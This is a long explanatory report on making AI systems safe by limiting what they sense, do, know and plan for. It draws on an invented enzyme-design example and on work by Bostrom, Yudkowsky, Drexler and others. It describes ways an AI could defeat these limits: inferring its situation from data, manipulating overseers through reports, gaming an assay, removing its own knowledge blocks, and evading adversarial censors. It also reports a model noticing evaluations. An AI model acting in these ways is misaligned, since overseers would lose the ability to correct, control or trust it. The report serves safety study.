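# Narrow AI systems built by limiting what they sense, do and know

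## The four limits: what a system senses, does, knows and plans for

A narrow AI system is competent in a limited domain, such as chess, driving or protein chemistry, whether or not it outperforms people there. Some AI safety researchers see narrowness as a goal because they think a system can't work against people without knowing a good deal about how people behave, how computers run and who can switch it off. If developers could build a system that is very able at one kind of work but ignorant of all that, it might be safe even if its goals turned out to be wrong.

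Narrowness comes in degrees. The entry on narrow AI on the discussion forum LessWrong describes large language models as fairly general, because text is such a large domain, but still less general than humans. It therefore helps to ask exactly what a particular system lacks, which requires knowing what its parts are.

### An agent as a loop

An agent uses its observations to update a world model, meaning whatever in the system lets it predict what will happen next and what would happen if it acted differently. It compares possible actions by their predicted results, carries one out, and then observes the changed world.

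In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) calls the middle of this loop agentic planning, meaning that the system uses a model of cause and effect to choose actions whose outcomes score well against some objective. The objective need not be an explicit formula, the plans can be short, and a system that can only answer questions may qualify. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses it to plan moves, counts as an agent under this definition. A thermostat does not, and neither does a language model that writes a business plan on request, unless it uses the plan to choose its own actions.

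The rest of this discussion uses an invented example in which a company wants an enzyme that breaks down a certain plastic. Each round, technicians make a few hundred candidate proteins, measure how fast each one works (an assay), and feed the table of results to an AI system. The system predicts how changes to the proteins would alter their activity and prints a new list of amino-acid sequences for the technicians to make. Its developers have limited what it senses to the table, what it does to printing the list, what it knows to chemistry, and what it plans for to one round at a time.

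### Four places to limit it

A system's sensors are all the channels through which it receives information, including text prompts, files and search results. The enzyme system's only sensor is the assay table. This shuts out email, the web and any document describing the system itself, but the tables still carry incidental information. Rows have dates and sample numbers, no results arrive at weekends, and the laboratory retests certain proteins and drops others. A good enough reasoner might infer from these patterns that a laboratory exists and that the people in it have goals. Limiting sensors also does not remove what a system learned earlier, so a language model trained on the whole web keeps that knowledge after it loses network access.

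Actuators are every channel through which a system affects anything outside itself, including text that people read. The enzyme system cannot run code, send messages or order supplies. It prints sequences. But the technicians then make the proteins, so a string of letters on a screen ends up as a substance in a flask, and the printout is an actuator like any other. It is also a wider channel than it looks. With 20 standard amino acids to choose from at each position, a protein 300 units long can carry nearly 1,300 bits of information, where a yes-or-no answer carries one. (Many channels run both ways. A web search is a sensor because results come in, and an actuator because the query goes out.)

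The limit on world knowledge restricts the system's internal model. The enzyme system's predictions use no facts about companies, operating systems or off-switches, so its plans cannot depend on them. It cannot plan to deceive a technician, for example, if its model contains no technicians. Developers can pursue this limit by data filtering, which removes chosen material from the training data, or by epistemic exclusion, which keeps a system from modelling some part of reality, such as other minds. However, a system with no concept of a person may still output the sequence of a deadly toxin. The system's ignorance may also be temporary, since whatever allowed it to learn chemistry may allow it to learn the rest once it encounters the relevant material.

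The last limit is the horizon, which is how far ahead a system plans, or how far ahead its developers look when they train it on the consequences of its actions. The enzyme system picks the batch that should score best in the next table and gives no weight to later tables, so it has no reason to submit mediocre enzymes now to keep the project running longer. Carlsmith argues more generally that myopic agents, which optimise only for immediate or very near outcomes, have weaker reasons to deceive people or gather resources, because the benefits of both mostly come late. He adds that a very capable system can do a lot of harm in a short time. A short horizon also makes a system indifferent to any later harm it causes. If the enzyme that wins the assay would go on to eat water pipes and cable insulation for years, the system would give that no weight.

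### Strategically relevant knowledge

The knowledge that matters most for safety is the kind a system would need to gain influence or avoid correction, such as how people, computers, institutions and its own training work. This report calls it strategically relevant knowledge. *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives an early list of such facts: the system is an AI, it runs on a computer, it has programmers whom it can model as agents, and all of this is part of a larger world that is relevant to its goals. A system that knows it runs on a computer, and that it can do nothing once the computer is off, knows enough to consider how to prevent a shutdown.

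Carlsmith proposes a rough test for what he calls strategic awareness. A system's models must let it predict, about as well as a human can, what would happen if it had more computing power and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, fails because it models only the game. A system must also use such knowledge when it makes plans. A language model might write an accurate essay on how companies shut down servers without using that knowledge to guide its own behaviour.

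Situational awareness is the part of this knowledge that concerns the system itself: what it is, how its developers trained it and where it is running. The term also covers the ability to use that knowledge. LessWrong's *Situational awareness* traces the usage to the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who described a cluster of skills that includes a system's understanding of its position relative to actors who may have power over it. Leading language models already have some of it. When Apollo Research, an outside group, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often on being tested that the group concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

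### Limits on ability and attempts at good goals

Most work on AI alignment tries to give a system good goals rather than limit its capabilities. EA Forum's *Capability control method* distinguishes capability control, which restricts what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which restricts its goals.

It is hard to give an AI system good goals. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers rewarded a system for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat-racing game, and it learned to drive in circles hitting the same blocks over and over. The enzyme system could go wrong in the same way, say by finding a protein that fools the assay without touching any plastic. The limits reduce the harm from such a mistake. The company loses a batch, but the system has no way to act on the discovery that fooling the technicians works too. A second benefit, in Carlsmith's view, is that a less capable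 system has a harder time getting and keeping power, and so has more reason to cooperate with people and make do with what they provide.

Limits on ability and limits on goals are not perfectly separate, and a limit on how far ahead a system plans has elements of both. Knowing only chemistry is a limit on ability, while caring only about the next table is a fact about the system's objective. Carlsmith accordingly classes specialisation as a way of controlling capabilities and myopia as a way of controlling objectives. Limiting the planning horizon therefore involves some of the difficulty of installing goals, because developers have to give the system a short-term objective and training may produce a different one.

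### Boxing, stunting and limited AGI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the early vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014), including "boxing", which means limiting an AI's contact with the world. John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, separates physical boxes from informational ones. A physical box gives the AI no robot arms and may surround it with a metal cage to block radio signals, which a processor might produce by shuffling its own electrons. An informational box restricts what flows in and out. In the extreme case, the machine receives typed questions and may answer only yes or no. Bostrom was sceptical even of that, because a person has to interact with the machine and people can be manipulated.

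Stunting means weakening the system itself, with slow hardware, little memory or limited data. Bostrom argued that too much stunting leaves ordinary, unintelligent software, while too little leaves a system that can overcome its handicaps. His example of limited data is close to the enzyme system: an AI that can process only facts about peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, and their chemistry. He thought this an uncertain safeguard because the data might contain circumstantial facts from which an intelligent system could infer others, or might bear on other fields in ways its makers had not noticed. Such a system could also work some things out with no data at all. Bostrom was writing about a superintelligence, though, and how much of this applies to a system that is excellent only at enzymes is an empirical question.

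Comments on *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, illustrate the difficulty. One reader proposed raising an AI with a list of forbidden subjects, including weapons, genetics, chip design and structured programming languages. The reader guessed that such an AI would need several weeks to learn hacking if it escaped onto the internet. Another replied that the ban on programming languages might be impossible, because understanding structure is probably part of general intelligence. Neither had evidence, but several weeks is a short delay, and if the reply is right, an effective ban might make the system much less useful.

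Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI alignment, started with the task an AI is given. Arbital's *Limited AGI* observes that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do, may need only bounded material and cognitive powers if its tasks are bounded. Its designers can then avoid running a dangerous search, rather than running it and making sure the answer comes out right. The entry also lists obstacles. Extra power helps with nearly any task, so a pull towards acquiring it will appear in many places, and designers would have to counter each one. A general system also has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes that someone could set to different strengths. In the enzyme system, the machinery that finds the pattern in the assay results may be the same machinery that would also find the pattern in the technicians'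 working hours.

### The same limits in 2026

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the claims that such arguments rest on. One family consists of claims that a system is safe because of what it cannot do. An actuation-limited claim might be that the system cannot send direct commands to industrial equipment, and an access-limited claim that it cannot connect to outside databases or the internet. A knowledge-limited claim is that it cannot retrieve or deduce anything beyond an approved body of knowledge. A goal-limited claim is that it has no persistent goals and starts no tasks of its own beyond a set session. This is close to a limit on its planning horizon.

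In these claims, the word "direct" does not rule out effects through a person who reads the output and acts on it. The word "deduce" makes the knowledge claim very strong, because keeping a subject out of the training data shows only that the model wasn't taught it, and the model might still work it out. Lee and colleagues make a related distinction between control-based and intrinsic limits. Limits on actuation and access are control-based, meaning that something outside the model or in the system's design enforces them, and an inspector can examine it. A limit on knowledge is intrinsic to the model, so there is no separate mechanism to inspect, and a developer has to support the claim largely by trying hard to disprove it.

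More than a hundred scientists, company researchers and officials met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research. They divided the risk differently, by autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how broad its scope is) and intelligence (how well it does its tasks), and judged systems high in all three the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has only intelligence, and a robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. A future self-driving car better than any human driver would have autonomy and intelligence, but they thought it would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it would lack generality. Developers can limit autonomy by confining what an agent can touch, generality by suppressing what a model knows about a dangerous subject, and intelligence by using no more than the job requires.

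Limits on sensors and actuators mostly reduce a system's autonomy, and limits on knowledge reduce its generality. Developers hope to use the four limits to reduce autonomy and generality without making the system less intelligent at its work.

### Two questions for every case

A system that lacks strategically relevant knowledge when its training ends may acquire it later. Arbital lists three ways this could happen: the system's programmers teach it the facts, it is general enough to learn them unaided, or it is so good at improving itself that it becomes general enough. A more ordinary way, not on Arbital's list, is that a customer connects the system to a search engine to make it more useful.

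One question about a limited system is whether it keeps human-like reasoning, which here means learning new tasks from few examples, drawing inferences over many steps, and applying ideas to unfamiliar problems. Carlsmith complains that talk of narrow and general AI conflates the ability to perform tasks with the ability to learn them. The distinction matters here because a system can perform one task superbly without being able to learn others. AlphaGo needs no knowledge of the world to play Go, but it can't learn to solve a different problem from a dozen worked examples. A system that could would be far more useful, but it would also be better able to work out what its makers had left out.

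The enzyme system would show that it can reason if it designed a working protein from a family new to it, given twenty measurements on that family. If it were still unable to predict, after a thousand such rounds, what would happen if it tried to stop someone from turning it off, that would show it had remained ignorant in the way intended.

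## An AI that does not model minds

The enzyme system has no concept of a person because its makers gave it only chemistry to learn from. Yudkowsky considered a far more capable machine, one that would normally form detailed ideas about people, and asked what its designers would gain by preventing this. He called the restricted machine a behaviorist genie. "Genie" is Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, and behaviorism was the school of psychology that studied what people do without theorising about their inner lives. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines it as an AI that models minds in no more detail than a whitelist of approved models allows. An approved model might treat customers as a stream of orders arriving at a certain rate. The machine could still excel at physics, materials and engineering, which Yudkowsky thought enough for some achievements that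 would change the world's situation.

He did not think the restriction alone would make the machine safe. Designers would still have to get it to stick to its task and accept correction, but he hoped the restriction would make that easier.

### Four dangers of modelling minds

One danger on Arbital's list is that the AI deceives or manipulates its programmers. If they might halt a system before it finishes a task, the system can benefit from predicting when they will do so and which progress report would reassure them. A system that compares ten versions of a report by how each programmer would react is already searching for ways to manipulate them, whatever its designers intended. A system that knows only that programmers halt it about once a week cannot run this search because it cannot predict their reactions to a report. Yudkowsky allowed that the system might need, as an exception, a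 richer model of its programmers' intentions that was still too poor for psychological manipulation, but he did not explain how to find that level of detail.

Another danger is what Bostrom called mindcrime, meaning moral harm that happens inside a computation. An AI surrounded by people will look for models that predict what they do. Yudkowsky argued in *Nonperson Predicates* that the most accurate of these may be a simulation detailed enough to be a person. If someone asked an accurate enough model of Yudkowsky who it was, it would answer that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a later entry he conceded that an advanced AI might reason about a spread of possible people without simulating any of them in full, but he thought even this shortcut might contain enough of a person to matter morally. An AI might consider many possible versions of each living human, so the number harmed could be huge.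 Even mundane work could lead to mindcrime, since following the directions on a toaster oven requires working out what the writer meant.

One remedy would be a test that certifies some programs as definitely not people and returns "don't know" for the rest. A test that always returned "don't know" would make no mistakes but would be useless, because the AI needs permission to run some complicated models. Approving whole classes of program, such as all models of gravity, is risky because a large enough system of orbiting bodies could in principle encode a computer, and the computer could encode a person.

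An AI that wonders why nobody has seen aliens, or whether it is living in a simulation, might start to reason about distant superintelligences, which may not exist. According to Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, it might model a hostile one so well that the model begins to work against its host. It might also predict that such a mind will do something terrible unless it changes its own goals, and give in to the threat. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented that he found this "really unconcerning". He expected an AI with that much computing power to already be thinking about how to think, and he worried that such ideas would lead other researchers to dismiss the whole field as crazy. Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind an AI that deliberately uses only a fraction of its power, and that might come to contain something smaller and hostile that does not limit itself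 in this way. Either way, distant superintelligences are probably the easiest subject to exclude, because there are no visible aliens and ignoring them should make few other predictions worse.

The remaining danger is self-improvement. An AI that cannot model AI minds, including its own, should find it harder to design a better version of itself. Yudkowsky claimed only that this would make self-improvement "somewhat less accessible", and that limited claim seems right, because a system can improve a program without any theory of the mind it is changing. It can try changes and keep whatever scores better, much as evolution did.

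### Gaps that spread, and gaps that close

Yudkowsky saw two broad ways to build such a machine. In one, the AI detects when a problem is becoming one about minds and hands it to the approved models. It would have to recognise these problems even when people affect the outcome only indirectly. In the other, people know every algorithm the AI runs and approve each new subject before the AI may model it. That takes a lot of vigilance. If the AI opened a new subject involving people once a second, its overseers would need to make 86,400 checks a day.

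Both designs depend on epistemic exclusion. When Yudkowsky set out the general idea in *Epistemic exclusion* (2015), nobody had investigated how to build an exclusion that a self-examining system would keep. One problem is that facts are linked. He asked how to make an AI that predicts everything else well but does not know what is in your basement. A simple attempt would probably produce an AI with something that did the same job as a model of the basement without technically being one. His other example is a mathematician who never knows or cares whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to 9, and any number whose digits add up to a multiple of 9 is divisible by 9, so the mathematician would have to ignore this rule whenever 333 came up. It is also unclear what should happen when someone asks for 3 times 111.

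The same thing could happen in the enzyme laboratory if the developers forbid the system to model the technicians. Suppose one technician reads her plates at once, while another goes to lunch first, and the extra hour makes every enzyme on his plates look more active. A system that could not represent this difference would attribute the higher activity to the mutations on his plates and favour them. Training therefore pushes it to add a hidden variable, "plate type 1 or 2", to absorb the difference. This variable is a small model of a person, even though it involves no concept of one. Now suppose the second technician sets the top ten sequences on each list aside and reads them last. The variable then depends on what the system prints, and a system that picks lists by their predicted scores may learn to exploit his habit by putting sequences in whatever order produces the highest measurements.

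A second difficulty arises when a system can reason about its own design. It may notice that its predictions go wrong on certain plates and trace the errors to the block. Better predictions make most goals easier to reach, so the system has a reason to remove the block or to write another program without it. Yudkowsky called an exclusion reflectively stable if the system neither models the subject nor wants to. He saw room for compromise, because designers exclude a subject for a practical reason and may not need the system to be both perfectly ignorant of it and perfectly accurate about everything else. For instance, the laboratory might tolerate "plate type" but not a model of what the technician hopes to find.

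A commenter on the behaviorist genie thought developers would accept such a loss of ability only if they were extremely well coordinated and every reasonable way of controlling AI had failed. The commenter also doubted that the exclusion would help much, because if an AI is under control until it starts thinking about people, that is "a super scary bug", and the underlying fault will probably cause trouble some other way. This is a good reason not to rely on the exclusion alone, but a weaker reason to reject it as a second safeguard, since a faulty system that can fool only an assay does less harm than one that can fool its makers.

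### Training a network to hide what it knows

A more concrete scheme came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research group. *Censoring out-of-domain representations*, a post on the Agent Foundations Forum, adapts a method from *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015). Researchers have used that method to make a network's internal representations reveal less about attributes such as a person's sex. The method has four parts. An encoder turns the data into an internal representation, and a decoder tries to rebuild the data from it. The average squared error of the rebuilt data indicates how much information survived. A predictor does the useful task, and an adversary tries to infer the hidden attribute from the representation. Training alternates between improving the adversary and improving the other three parts.

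The forum proposal attaches an adversary to an agent:

1. The agent works on its task, and its layers produce internal activations as usual.
2. The adversary, a separate network, reads those activations and tries to answer questions about the forbidden subject.
3. Training adjusts the adversary so that it answers better.
4. The same training signal also passes back into the agent, but with its sign reversed, so the agent's connections change in whatever way makes the adversary answer worse.

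Complete ignorance of the outside world might ruin the agent's work, so the scheme erases only what goes beyond a simple model that the designers know to be safe. One way to write this is to let T be the agent's error on its task, A the adversary's error on the forbidden questions, and B the safe model's error on the same questions. The adversary learns to make A small, and the agent learns to make

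T + λ · max(0, B − A)

small, where λ sets how much performance the designers will give up for ignorance. The agent pays a penalty only while its activations let the adversary beat the safe model.

The post suggests trying this on a program that plays text adventure games and should understand human psychology no better than a basic language model does. The adversary would try to predict conversations between people. The post also suggests an AI that does engineering or chemistry inside a closed box, where the adversary would try to infer facts about objects outside the box, including the AI's own hardware. The enzyme system is close to this case, and its adversary would try to infer from the activations who had handled each plate. But the measurements depend on who handled the plate, so erasing that information makes the system's predictions worse, and the developers have to account for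 this when they choose λ.

The two networks are hard to keep in balance. An adversary that is too good gives the other network only a weak signal about how to improve, and one that is too poor gives an uninformative signal. The 2015 work discusses pausing the adversary's training when the adversary's accuracy rises above about 90 per cent, and the other network's training when it falls below about 60 per cent. A more lasting weakness, which *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns about, is that a stronger adversary may still recover what a weaker one could not. Passing the test therefore shows only that one particular adversary failed. This matters a good deal in an agent, because its later layers also read those activations and may read them better than any network the designers attach.

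Designers must also supply the adversary's questions. They can write a blacklist of questions about forbidden subjects, such as conversations or computer hardware, but they can't list everything outside enzyme chemistry. One commenter on the proposal predicted that the agent would settle on the best solution that did not trigger that specific adversary. Another commenter thought a whitelist, which would forbid everything except approved subjects, would clearly be more reliable. In this commenter's sketch, designers start with a censor strong enough to remove all of the agent's knowledge, for example by stopping the agent from predicting anything about its inputs. They then prevent the censor from affecting anything relevant to the approved domain.

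Some body of data has to define the domain, and it may do so too broadly or too narrowly. If assay tables define enzyme chemistry, any trace of the lab's lunch hour in those tables counts as enzyme chemistry. The commenter proposed a small test with a translation system that learns to translate between languages A and B and between B and C. The system can then translate from A to C without training on that pair. Researchers could suppress translation from A to C and see whether translation from C to A disappears as well.

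Another participant conceded that the original scheme would fail against an extremely capable system, because it makes learning about the outside world less rewarding but not impossible. The agent has a strong incentive to learn obvious facts just outside the box, but little incentive to learn more distant ones until it knows the nearer ones, so censoring the nearer facts might delay its learning the rest.

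### The case against human models

Researchers found it hard to write down what people want, so by 2019 much of AI safety research aimed to build systems that learned it from human approval, behaviour or debate. By contrast, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) for more work on systems that lack a human model, meaning a model that predicts what people think, want or do. They began with the problem of checking an AI's work.

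Suppose a city asks an AI to design its transit system. Engineers first test the AI on made-up cities, and the designs look good. If the AI has no model of people, this is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good. If it has a model of what people approve of, it may have found designs that only look good, which may be easier to find than good ones. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, and whose marks become a worse measure of their knowledge as they rise. Leaving out human models reduces the problem but does not remove it. Engineers who reject bad-looking designs and then debug the system will still drift towards systems whose designs only look good. But this pressure acts only when they audit the system, whereas a system with a human model can search for convincing designs the whole time it runs.

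They also argued that ordinary programming errors would do less damage. If someone gets a plus or minus sign wrong in the objective, a puzzle-solving system tries to get puzzles wrong, while a system built around human preferences tries to frustrate those preferences. Similarly, a system that predicts people accurately needs only a small change to become one that manipulates them. Someone could also put pressure on a system that cares about human values by threatening those values. Kumar and Garrabrant added mindcrime and a risk they thought small, that a system that predicts goal-directed people may end up with goal-directed parts of its own.

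They acknowledged several drawbacks. A transit system is for people, so it is hard even to state the task without describing them, and even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever set them. Without a human model, someone has to specify the task exactly, and exact specifications usually leave out something people care about. It is also unclear how a highly capable theorem prover with no information about human values would lead to a good future. Since a human model is worth building only if it is built very well, they thought designers should decide early whether to include one.

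### Oversight as a source of knowledge about people

Two years later Garrabrant discussed the idea with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Shah started from the view that how much a system learns about people depends mostly on its task and much less on the training method. Garrabrant answered that this depends on what the trainers judge. If they judge only results, such as whether a predicted orbit was correct, their feedback need not contain much information about humans. If they also judge the reasoning behind the results, the system has to learn what human overseers count as good reasoning.

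Shah accepted this. He guessed, using a number he admitted he had made up, that judging a physics system's reasoning would give it ten times as much information about humans, whereas a sales or marketing system would gain perhaps 1 per cent more. But he saw this as a drawback of Garrabrant's plan, because supervising how a system thinks could make it much safer, and developers who want the system to stay ignorant of people would have to give up much of that supervision.

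Garrabrant replied that the two dangers are different. A system that learns to reason without supervision may develop alien habits of thought, while a supervised one may learn to manipulate its supervisors. He did not know which was worse, but far fewer people were working on ways to avoid human models, so he wanted some people to try, perhaps with an AI trained only on science and mathematics. He also had a newer argument, which he considered stronger than any in the 2019 post. With twenty years of work, people might learn to look inside a system and tell whether it is thinking about physics or about humans, but he had no hope that they could tell whether a system that thinks about humans is helping them or manipulating them. If a system were meant to have no human models at all, inspectors might be able to check that it had none.

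Shah was more optimistic about oversight and thought the plan without human models far less likely to succeed. He also expected the plan to become less safe as systems improved. A system somewhat smarter than people but ignorant of them would have trouble deceiving them. A vastly smarter one might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, and it could then learn about people very quickly.

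A related objection concerns what some alignment researchers call a "core of generality". Suppose designers build an AI out of parts and switch off the part that predicts people. To be useful, the AI still needs some general ability to learn skills its designers did not foresee, such as repairing a machine that nobody has invented yet. If predicting people would help with a task, the AI can use that ability to build a new human model from scratch, so switching off the original part only delays it. Designers can also try to keep all evidence of people out of the AI's data and surroundings, but they then face the leaks that Bostrom warned of. Another option is to leave the ability in place and train a detector that makes any thought of manipulation unrewarding. A detector that mostly works seems feasible, but one that always works may be impossible.

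### The machinery for beliefs in language models

The behaviorist genie needs a boundary between reasoning about minds and reasoning about everything else. Researchers can look for one in language models, which already reason about minds and whose internals can be examined. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that leading models match people on many tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants, although small changes in a test's format can make them answer wrongly. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it.

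Attempts to damage a model's theory of mind have tended to damage other abilities too. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) found that theory of mind depends on a very small set of weights. Disturbing those weights also harmed the models' ability to locate information in a text and to understand language. In models that use a common method of encoding word order, it disrupted that encoding, which is a much more basic function than theory of mind.

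*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest thing to a removal experiment, carried out on 20 models. The researchers looked for units that responded differently to stories about people's beliefs and desires than to matched stories without them, such as one about an out-of-date bus timetable. They then set up to 1 per cent of each model's units to zero. Theory of mind got worse, and so did pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. Basic grammar and inference showed no clear decline. However, tracking what happens to objects in a story suffered about as much as the social tasks, so the experiment did not separate reasoning about minds from reasoning about objects. Much of the damage was also not specific to the chosen units. Theory of mind fell by 0.25 on the scale of the researchers' statistical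 model, only 0.06 more than when they zeroed an equal number of units that had barely responded to the difference between the stories.

What a model says about minds can change with little effect on its ability to reason about them. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that safety training makes models less inclined to attribute minds to things. When the experimenters removed the effects of this training, scores on two theory-of-mind tests did not change significantly (−1.4 and +0.2 percentage points). If developers tried to build a model that cannot reason about minds, they therefore could not check the result by asking it whether it believes in minds.

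*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) offers a possible reason why the cuts are so messy. It tested two models, with 14 and 27 billion parameters, on three kinds of problem with the same structure. In one, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and leaves, and then Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In another, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. The third is a few lines of Python code. If a program makes b a copy of the list a and then changes a, b keeps its old contents, but if b is another name for a, b changes too.

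The researchers took the output of one attention head, a small component that moves information between positions in the text, from a run on one prompt and inserted it into a run on another. They repeated this for every head to see which ones changed the answer. In the smaller model, which they studied most closely, heads in the middle layers registered whether a belief, picture or copy no longer matched the current state of the world, and later heads retrieved the old or new answer accordingly. The pattern of effects across heads for beliefs correlated at 0.87 with that for Python and at 0.76 with that for photographs. The researchers also extracted a "gone out of date" signal from the photograph problems and added it to the belief problems. It shifted the model's answers about Alice slightly more than the signal from the belief problems themselves did. *Belief-reality separation lives in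 routing over a shared value slot* (2026) similarly suggests that models handle belief and reality by routing information through a shared slot.

In each of these simple stories, one belief goes out of date once, and manipulating a person takes much more than keeping track of that. Sahin and colleagues also leave open whether the models have other circuits that deal only with beliefs. Still, a designer who removed the circuits they found would probably get a model that mishandles old photographs and copied lists, while keeping them so that the model could program would also keep much of what it needs to keep track of someone's false belief.

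## A general learner taught one speciality

It is hard to cut one subject out of a language model when the same parts handle both false beliefs and copied lists. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had earlier proposed removing nearly everything a system knows and then teaching it one subject. He had in mind a situation in which developers have AI systems that can build better AI systems, nobody understands how they work inside, people will use them anyway because they are so valuable, and nobody knows how to make a superintelligent agent safe.

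Drexler saw two paths from there. On the dangerous one, a system improves itself without guidance, learns about the world in general, forms long-range goals, plans on a global scale and finds effective ways to carry out its plans. On the other, developers measure each round of improvement and record it so they can repeat it. They use this process to make learners with very little content, then teach them specialised knowledge. The resulting systems work on the problems people give them, using the computing power people assign, and return answers.

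He assumed that the ability to improve AI arrives before AI becomes dangerous, or that developers can return to an earlier, harmless version and redo the work. If neither is true, the system doing the emptying might already be hostile.

### Emptying the learner

Minimum description length, the "MDL" of the title, is the principle that the best explanation of data is the one that lets you write down the data in the least space, counting the space the explanation takes up. Suppose an enzyme's activity roughly doubles with each 10-degree rise in temperature. You can record sixty measurements by writing the rule once and adding sixty small corrections, which need fewer digits than listing the measurements in full. A formula with sixty adjustable terms could fit every measurement exactly, but it would take up as much space as the full list.

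Drexler applied this kind of measure to the AI itself. He imagined an operator, Improve, with three inputs: an AI that does the rewriting, an AI for it to rewrite, and a measure of success. If the measure is performance, the result is a smarter AI. If the measure is small size, and the new system must still pass certain tests, the result is a more compact one. Distillation uses the initial AI in both roles:

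Improve(initial AI, initial AI, shortest description that passes the tests) → distilled learner

Each candidate takes the tests after a course of study, so it needs the ability to learn chess, for example, but storing chess openings would only make it longer. It leaves out vocabulary for the same reason. Nobody can deduce the words of English or Chicomuceltec (an extinct Mayan language) from first principles, so the learner must be taught them. The same is true of most of history and biology, and of the parts of chemistry that depend on measured quantities such as the mass of the electron. Drexler expected the learner to keep the formal sciences, at least implicitly: mathematics, logic, statistics, computer science and the study of systems.

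Computer science is an awkward item on that list, because knowing how computers work is part of what a system would need to resist a shutdown. Drexler also required the distilled learner to be able to improve AI systems. The learner would know nothing about any particular company or person, but it would be well prepared to understand a description of its own hardware.

A specific plan to act on the outside world must contain information about that world. This information takes up space and does not help with the tests, so distillation should tend to remove it. A hostile system might try to protect a plan by weaving it into structures that the learner needs. Drexler replied that the rewriting AI could build a fresh, simpler structure that does the same job, and that nobody has to understand a needlessly complex structure to discard it. This works only if the rewriting AI actually looks for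 the smallest system, which is why he wanted to start from a harmless version.

Developers also have to decide what counts as small. The textbook definition uses the length of a program for a Turing machine, an idealised computer, which Drexler thought impractical. He suggested using a high-level programming language with a library of algorithms that programs could call by number. Calling an algorithm from the library would add almost nothing to a program's length, so developers would need to check the library for unwanted knowledge too.

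### Tutoring and freezing the specialists

Developers first give the distilled learner generic material that teaches it how to learn. They then make many copies and give each its own curriculum. Drexler called control over this material "knowledge metering". It is appealing because developers do not have to decode the system's internals. If the learner starts almost empty, they can use a record of everything it has read to work out the limits of what it can know.

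Restricting what a learner is taught only loosely limits what it knows, because it can also infer things. Drexler thought developers could sometimes see clearly how much a learner would infer, but that this could be "extraordinarily hard to judge" when it had samples of everyday knowledge about the world. The specialities he gave as promising examples were correspondingly technical, such as proving theorems, designing computers, and solving the combined structural, thermal and aerodynamic problems of hypersonic aircraft.

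Tasks can also leak information. The enzyme system's assay tables, for example, show dates and have gaps at weekends. Drexler's remedy was to start every task from the same saved state, so that a system cannot build up a picture of the laboratory over many rounds. The system would also forget useful chemistry, but the developers could keep selected results in a catalogue for it to consult, such as a list of sequences with their measured activities.

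A second round of distillation could remove a trained specialist's ability to learn anything new. The specialist would then stay ignorant of what it hadn't been taught, but it also couldn't take twenty measurements on an unfamiliar protein family and work out how that family behaves. Restarting it from a saved state after each task preserves more of its usefulness, because it can still learn from the measurements during the task and forgets them only when the task ends.

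One narrow specialist can rarely solve a whole problem, so Drexler proposed linking several. In his engineering example, a program that chats and sketches with the user passes the requirements to a second program, which turns them into a formal physical description. Other programs generate designs, test them in simulation and store the good ones. Only the programs nearest the user need any knowledge of human language. Drexler warned that developers could also combine safe parts into a dangerous whole. He wrote that circuit design and strategic planning lie on the same continuum of working out the means to an end.

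### From specialists to services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) extended this to AI development as a whole, under the name comprehensive AI services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part. In Drexler's account, general intelligence is the ability to develop new abilities, and this too can be a service, or a group of services that propose, build, test and criticise new systems. Together, the services could do whatever people might want from a general agent, including improving AI technology, even though none of them is a general agent.

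Much of the argument depends on the distinction between learning tasks and performing them, which Carlsmith also draws. If a drug stopped an expert from forming new long-term memories, he could still solve difficult problems. Software companies routinely separate the two by training a system and then releasing a fixed version.

Drexler also argued that strong optimisation can make a system narrower, just as a car built for racing cannot carry a busload of passengers. If developers penalise a system for the computing power it uses, training will tend to remove abilities that do not help with its task. He expected that a system trained with access to an efficient outside tool would not develop its own version of that tool.

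By 2019, however, Drexler put less weight on keeping systems ignorant. He still described tight limits on knowledge as one way to restrict a system, but noted that some tasks need broad knowledge of the human world. A good translator has to understand jokes, chemistry textbooks and accounts of football matches. He thought a translation system could know all this and remain safe, because its job is only to turn one string of text into another and nothing in its training rewards it for doing more.

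Drexler's example of a translator looks less convincing now, because a language model also turns one string of text into another, and developers have made such models into agents by running them in a loop and letting their output trigger commands. Drexler foresaw that people could use AI services to build dangerous agents. But a translator with extensive knowledge of people would be a better starting point for such an agent than a system with knowledge only of enzymes.

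### Learning a narrow skill on its own

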